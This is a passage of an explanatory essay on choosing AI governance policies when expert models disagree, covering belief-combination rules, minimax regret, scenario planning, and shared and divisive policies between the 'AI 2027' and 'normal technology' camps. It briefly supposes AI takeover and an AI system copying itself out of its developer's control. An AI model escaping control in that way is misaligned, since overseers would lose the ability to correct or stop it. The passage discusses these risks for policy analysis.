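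The results also depend on what A and B meant by the other 85% and 80%. If they meant ignorance, with no evidence against a catastrophe, both rules give a combined Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If an analyst instead keeps the original triplets but treats each expert as only 30% reliable, counting the other 70% as ignorance, both rules give a Belief of about 8% and a Plausibility of just under 60%. Lohn therefore advises officials to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

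He admits that the rules can give very different and sometimes paradoxical answers, and that none is always best. Experts would still have to put numbers on something nobody can measure, and they might be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, which they have practiced more. His main aim is clearer communication.

The best-known paradox of Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh and can be adapted to AI. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to an AI takeover and 1% to catastrophic misuse, while a second assigns 99% to gradual disempowerment and 1% to misuse. If only one of these outcomes can happen, misuse is the only one both experts consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01%. Dempster's rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and makes misuse certain, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule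 leaves misuse at 0.01% and counts the rest as ignorance, which is safer but gives an official almost no information.

Another problem with Yager's rule is that its result depends on the order in which the experts are combined. Suppose a third expert, like A, assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe. Adding this expert after A and B raises Belief from 3% to 4.8%, even though the third expert thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Combining A and the third expert first, then adding B, gives 5.6%.

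Assuming no ignorance, Dempster's rule combines the two camps' final medians of 20% and 0.12% into 0.03%. This is a quarter of the skeptics' figure, so it would be a poor summary of the dispute. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.02% and a Plausibility of 20%, which is not much more informative than the two medians.

The method helps when people have the same outcome in mind but differ in how much they think they know. It helps much less when their models contain different variables. A triplet doesn't show whether someone's evidence against catastrophe is about hospitals adopting AI slowly or about alignment being easy, and combining triplets doesn't connect the two arguments.

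It also works badly for people who have evidence but decline to give a probability. An analyst might enter Narayanan and Kapoor's view as complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1]. Combining that with any other triplet leaves the other one unchanged, so the result would ignore their reasons for thinking that people can keep AI under control.

### Choosing a policy without a weight

An official may not need a combined figure if one policy is at least as good as another under every model and better under at least one. Decision theorists call the worse policy "dominated" and agree that she should drop it. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that choosing among the remaining policies is the hard part, because no rule for doing so is best in all circumstances. Putting a precise weight on each camp's model is a strong assumption, and they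 warn that stronger assumptions produce stronger but less credible conclusions.

The invented figures below show how the choice of rule matters. Each loss includes the harm expected from AI under that model and the cost of the policy, so lower is better.

| Policy | Loss if the concerned model is right | Loss if the skeptical model is right | Worst loss | Worst regret | Expected loss, 10% weight on the concerned model | Expected loss, 50% weight |
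|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | **10** | 50 |
| Safeguards | 65 | 5 | 65 | **45** | 11 | **35** |
| Halt AI development | 20 | 60 | **60** | 60 | 56 | 40 |

*Bold marks the lowest figure in each of the last four columns.*

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines regret as how much worse an action turns out than the best one available in the same circumstances. Safeguards have a regret of 45 if the concerned model is right, because the best policy is then a halt, with a loss of 20. If the skeptical model is right, safeguards have a regret of 5.

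Under minimax regret, officials choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is safeguards. Under maximin, they choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the halt. In climate economics, maximin decisions are often too conservative, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025). If officials use a mixture of the models, a 10% weight on the concerned model favors adding no new measures. Any weight between 12.5% and 55% favors safeguards, so officials who disagree widely about the models could still choose the same policy.

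Minimax regret avoids the dispute over weights, but its result depends on which policies are compared. Suppose someone adds a permanent worldwide ban on computing, with a loss of 0 if the concerned model is right and 200 if the skeptical one is. Hardly anyone would choose the ban, but including it raises the regret of the other policies under the concerned model. The worst regret for safeguards rises to 65, while the worst regret for the halt stays at 60, so the rule now selects the halt.

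The rule also gives a lot of influence to whichever model predicts the largest losses, regardless of how credible that model is. If the losses in the concerned column were ten times as large, the halt would have the smallest worst regret even if the ban were not on the list. A skeptic who objects to a 10% weight on an unsupported disaster model has even more reason to object to a rule that uses no weights.

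In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) used minimax regret on a much larger set of rival models. They built 100 versions of a climate and economic model, found the best emissions policy for each, and tested every policy in every version. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy that gave all the versions equal weight took nearly 30 years longer. The policies differed because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much produced, on average, around four times as much regret as emitting that much too little.

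The climate models had a common measure of welfare, and all of them could evaluate any emissions policy. The AI camps have neither advantage.

### Testing plans against many futures

Robust Decision Making starts with a proposed policy and tests it by computer in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Analysts look for the conditions in which the policy fails, then revise it or decide in advance what to do if those conditions appear. *Rebooting AI Governance* proposed applying methods of this kind to AI, but *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal, reported no known simulations of this kind for AI governance.

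Generating thousands of futures doesn't guarantee variety, because a variable missing from the software, such as how slowly firms adopt AI, will be missing from every future. A useful test would therefore include models with different structures as well as different numbers. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) presents the use of several models as a central feature of this approach, along with learning and public participation.

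People can plan ahead without a simulation. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that people who can't agree on probabilities can still tell each other how they would respond to a warning sign. He proposes a public registry of scenarios, such as one in which an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. For each scenario, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

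Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They concede that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be little time to observe and adjust. This is a reason to prepare responses before anyone sees either trigger.

### Policies that both camps accept

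In their joint statement in Asterisk, the two sides in the "AI 2027" debate give forecasts and also support several policies that make sense under both models, though often for different reasons.

| Policy | Reason if "AI 2027" is right | Reason if AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to disclose safety measures, and have independent auditors test systems during and after training | Outsiders may notice dangerous systems before AI progress accelerates | Regulators and users learn how systems fail |
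| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own | A misaligned system has fewer ways to gain power | Control stays with people, and unreliable systems do less damage |
| Watch for rapid capability gains that a company keeps secret | AI may be improving itself very fast | Oversight and coordination need accurate information anyway |

Critical systems include data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. The signers also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers and more technical expertise in government. They agree that alignment remains unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that society needs ways to control AI that would work even on misaligned systems.

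Such policies should leave little to regret if they prove unnecessary and help a lot if they're needed. The statement doesn't estimate their downsides, however. Publishing a safety report has little downside, but keeping AI out of some decisions could mean giving up real benefits.

The agreement may also be temporary. The "AI 2027" side expects methods of control to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, which would make alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls other than alignment to keep working. The "AI 2027" side also thinks people might eventually hand important decisions in critical systems to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled. The shared policy therefore applies to current systems, and the two sides could disagree about when it should end.

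People can support a policy without accepting the model behind it. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right, partly because slowing down a country's defenses is more dangerous if AI is abnormal. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) looks for policies that would prepare governments for many possible futures, and emphasizes building their capacity to respond. It assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more government capacity, but they don't need that assumption.

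Agreement hasn't guaranteed action. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) noted that the US federal government had taken no concrete steps on shared proposals such as transparency and auditing. An executive order the next month called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to leading models ("The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", Lawfare, October 2026). Early access doesn't provide the public reporting and independent audits that the signers wanted.

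### Policies that divide the models

Other policies help under one model and do harm under the other. The clearest example is nonproliferation, limiting how many people and companies have powerful AI. If superintelligence is coming, nonproliferation helps because governments can watch a few developers more easily than thousands. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would concentrate the market and make many products depend on the same few models, so that one flaw could affect them all. They prefer resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

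Most of their resilience proposals are "no regret" policies, such as early warning systems and better defenses against cyberattacks. But they also want to encourage competition, including by releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. A developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so if the concerned camp is right, it might be too late to change course.

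Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between the models is unlikely to work, though it may be possible on some details. In 2026 they estimated that nonproliferation could delay wide access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and they accepted that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Both camps could support a short delay, but they would still disagree about licensing every powerful model or banning open releases, measures that Narayanan and Kapoor consider ineffective and a threat to freedom.

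The camps disagree most about a treaty to halt work toward superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the two possible errors. Countries that wrongly reject the treaty could cause human extinction, while a country that wrongly halts would lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and might fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. With the errors framed this way, minimax regret strongly favors signing.

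But the camps also disagree about the entries in a table of losses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation could make catastrophe more likely, while the treaty's supporters expect a halt to prevent it. The two sides also have no agreed way to weigh lives, economic growth and freedom from government restrictions against each other. Choosing a different decision rule can't resolve this, because every rule requires estimates of each policy's effects and how much they matter.

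### The case against using probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these figures. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's guess doesn't provide it. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and think it may help private companies.

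They consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to use the record of similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and know the physics, but no such theory covers AI and the governments that respond to it. The third is personal judgment, but people's judgments differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

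A good record on other questions doesn't help much either, because scores barely penalize overestimating rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for a logarithmic score to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

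This example makes overestimates seem harder to detect than they are, because it mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones. If someone assigns a 1% probability to each of 500 independent events and none happens, that result had less than a 1% chance by her own estimates, so she was probably overestimating. But nobody has 500 events comparable to AI extinction, so the objection still applies there.

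Defenders of probabilities reply that people who have to act still face the problem even if they refuse to give a number. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that insurers, AI companies and governments will need to assess possible losses however much regulation there is. An insurer that covers AI disasters has to set a premium, which implies a judgment about the risk.

A government's choice can also imply a limit on the probability. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that officials value at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The policy is worth its cost if the original risk is above this threshold:

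threshold = cost / (harm × share of risk removed) = $10 billion / ($100 trillion × 0.5) = 0.02%

Officials who accept these figures but reject the policy as too expensive are acting as if the risk is below 0.02%, though their choice doesn't commit them to an exact probability. This inference doesn't apply to someone who rejects the policy because it might increase the risk or because the state has no right to impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor give both reasons for opposing restrictions on AI development, so their opposition alone doesn't imply an estimate of the risk.

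Their test for good policies is harder to defend. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". One reader replied that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The original test favors the skeptical model because it rules out any measure whose only benefit is preventing the catastrophe, just as it would rule out fire insurance for a house with a negligible risk of fire.

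Officials can often decide using only a range. The $10 billion policy passes at both 0.12% and 20% because its threshold is 0.02%. If a halt to AI development cost $4 trillion and also halved the risk, its threshold would be 8%, and the two camps would disagree about it. An official who mixed their models would support the halt only if she gave the concerned camp's model more than about 40% of the weight. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how she could justify that weight to the people who had to bear the cost.
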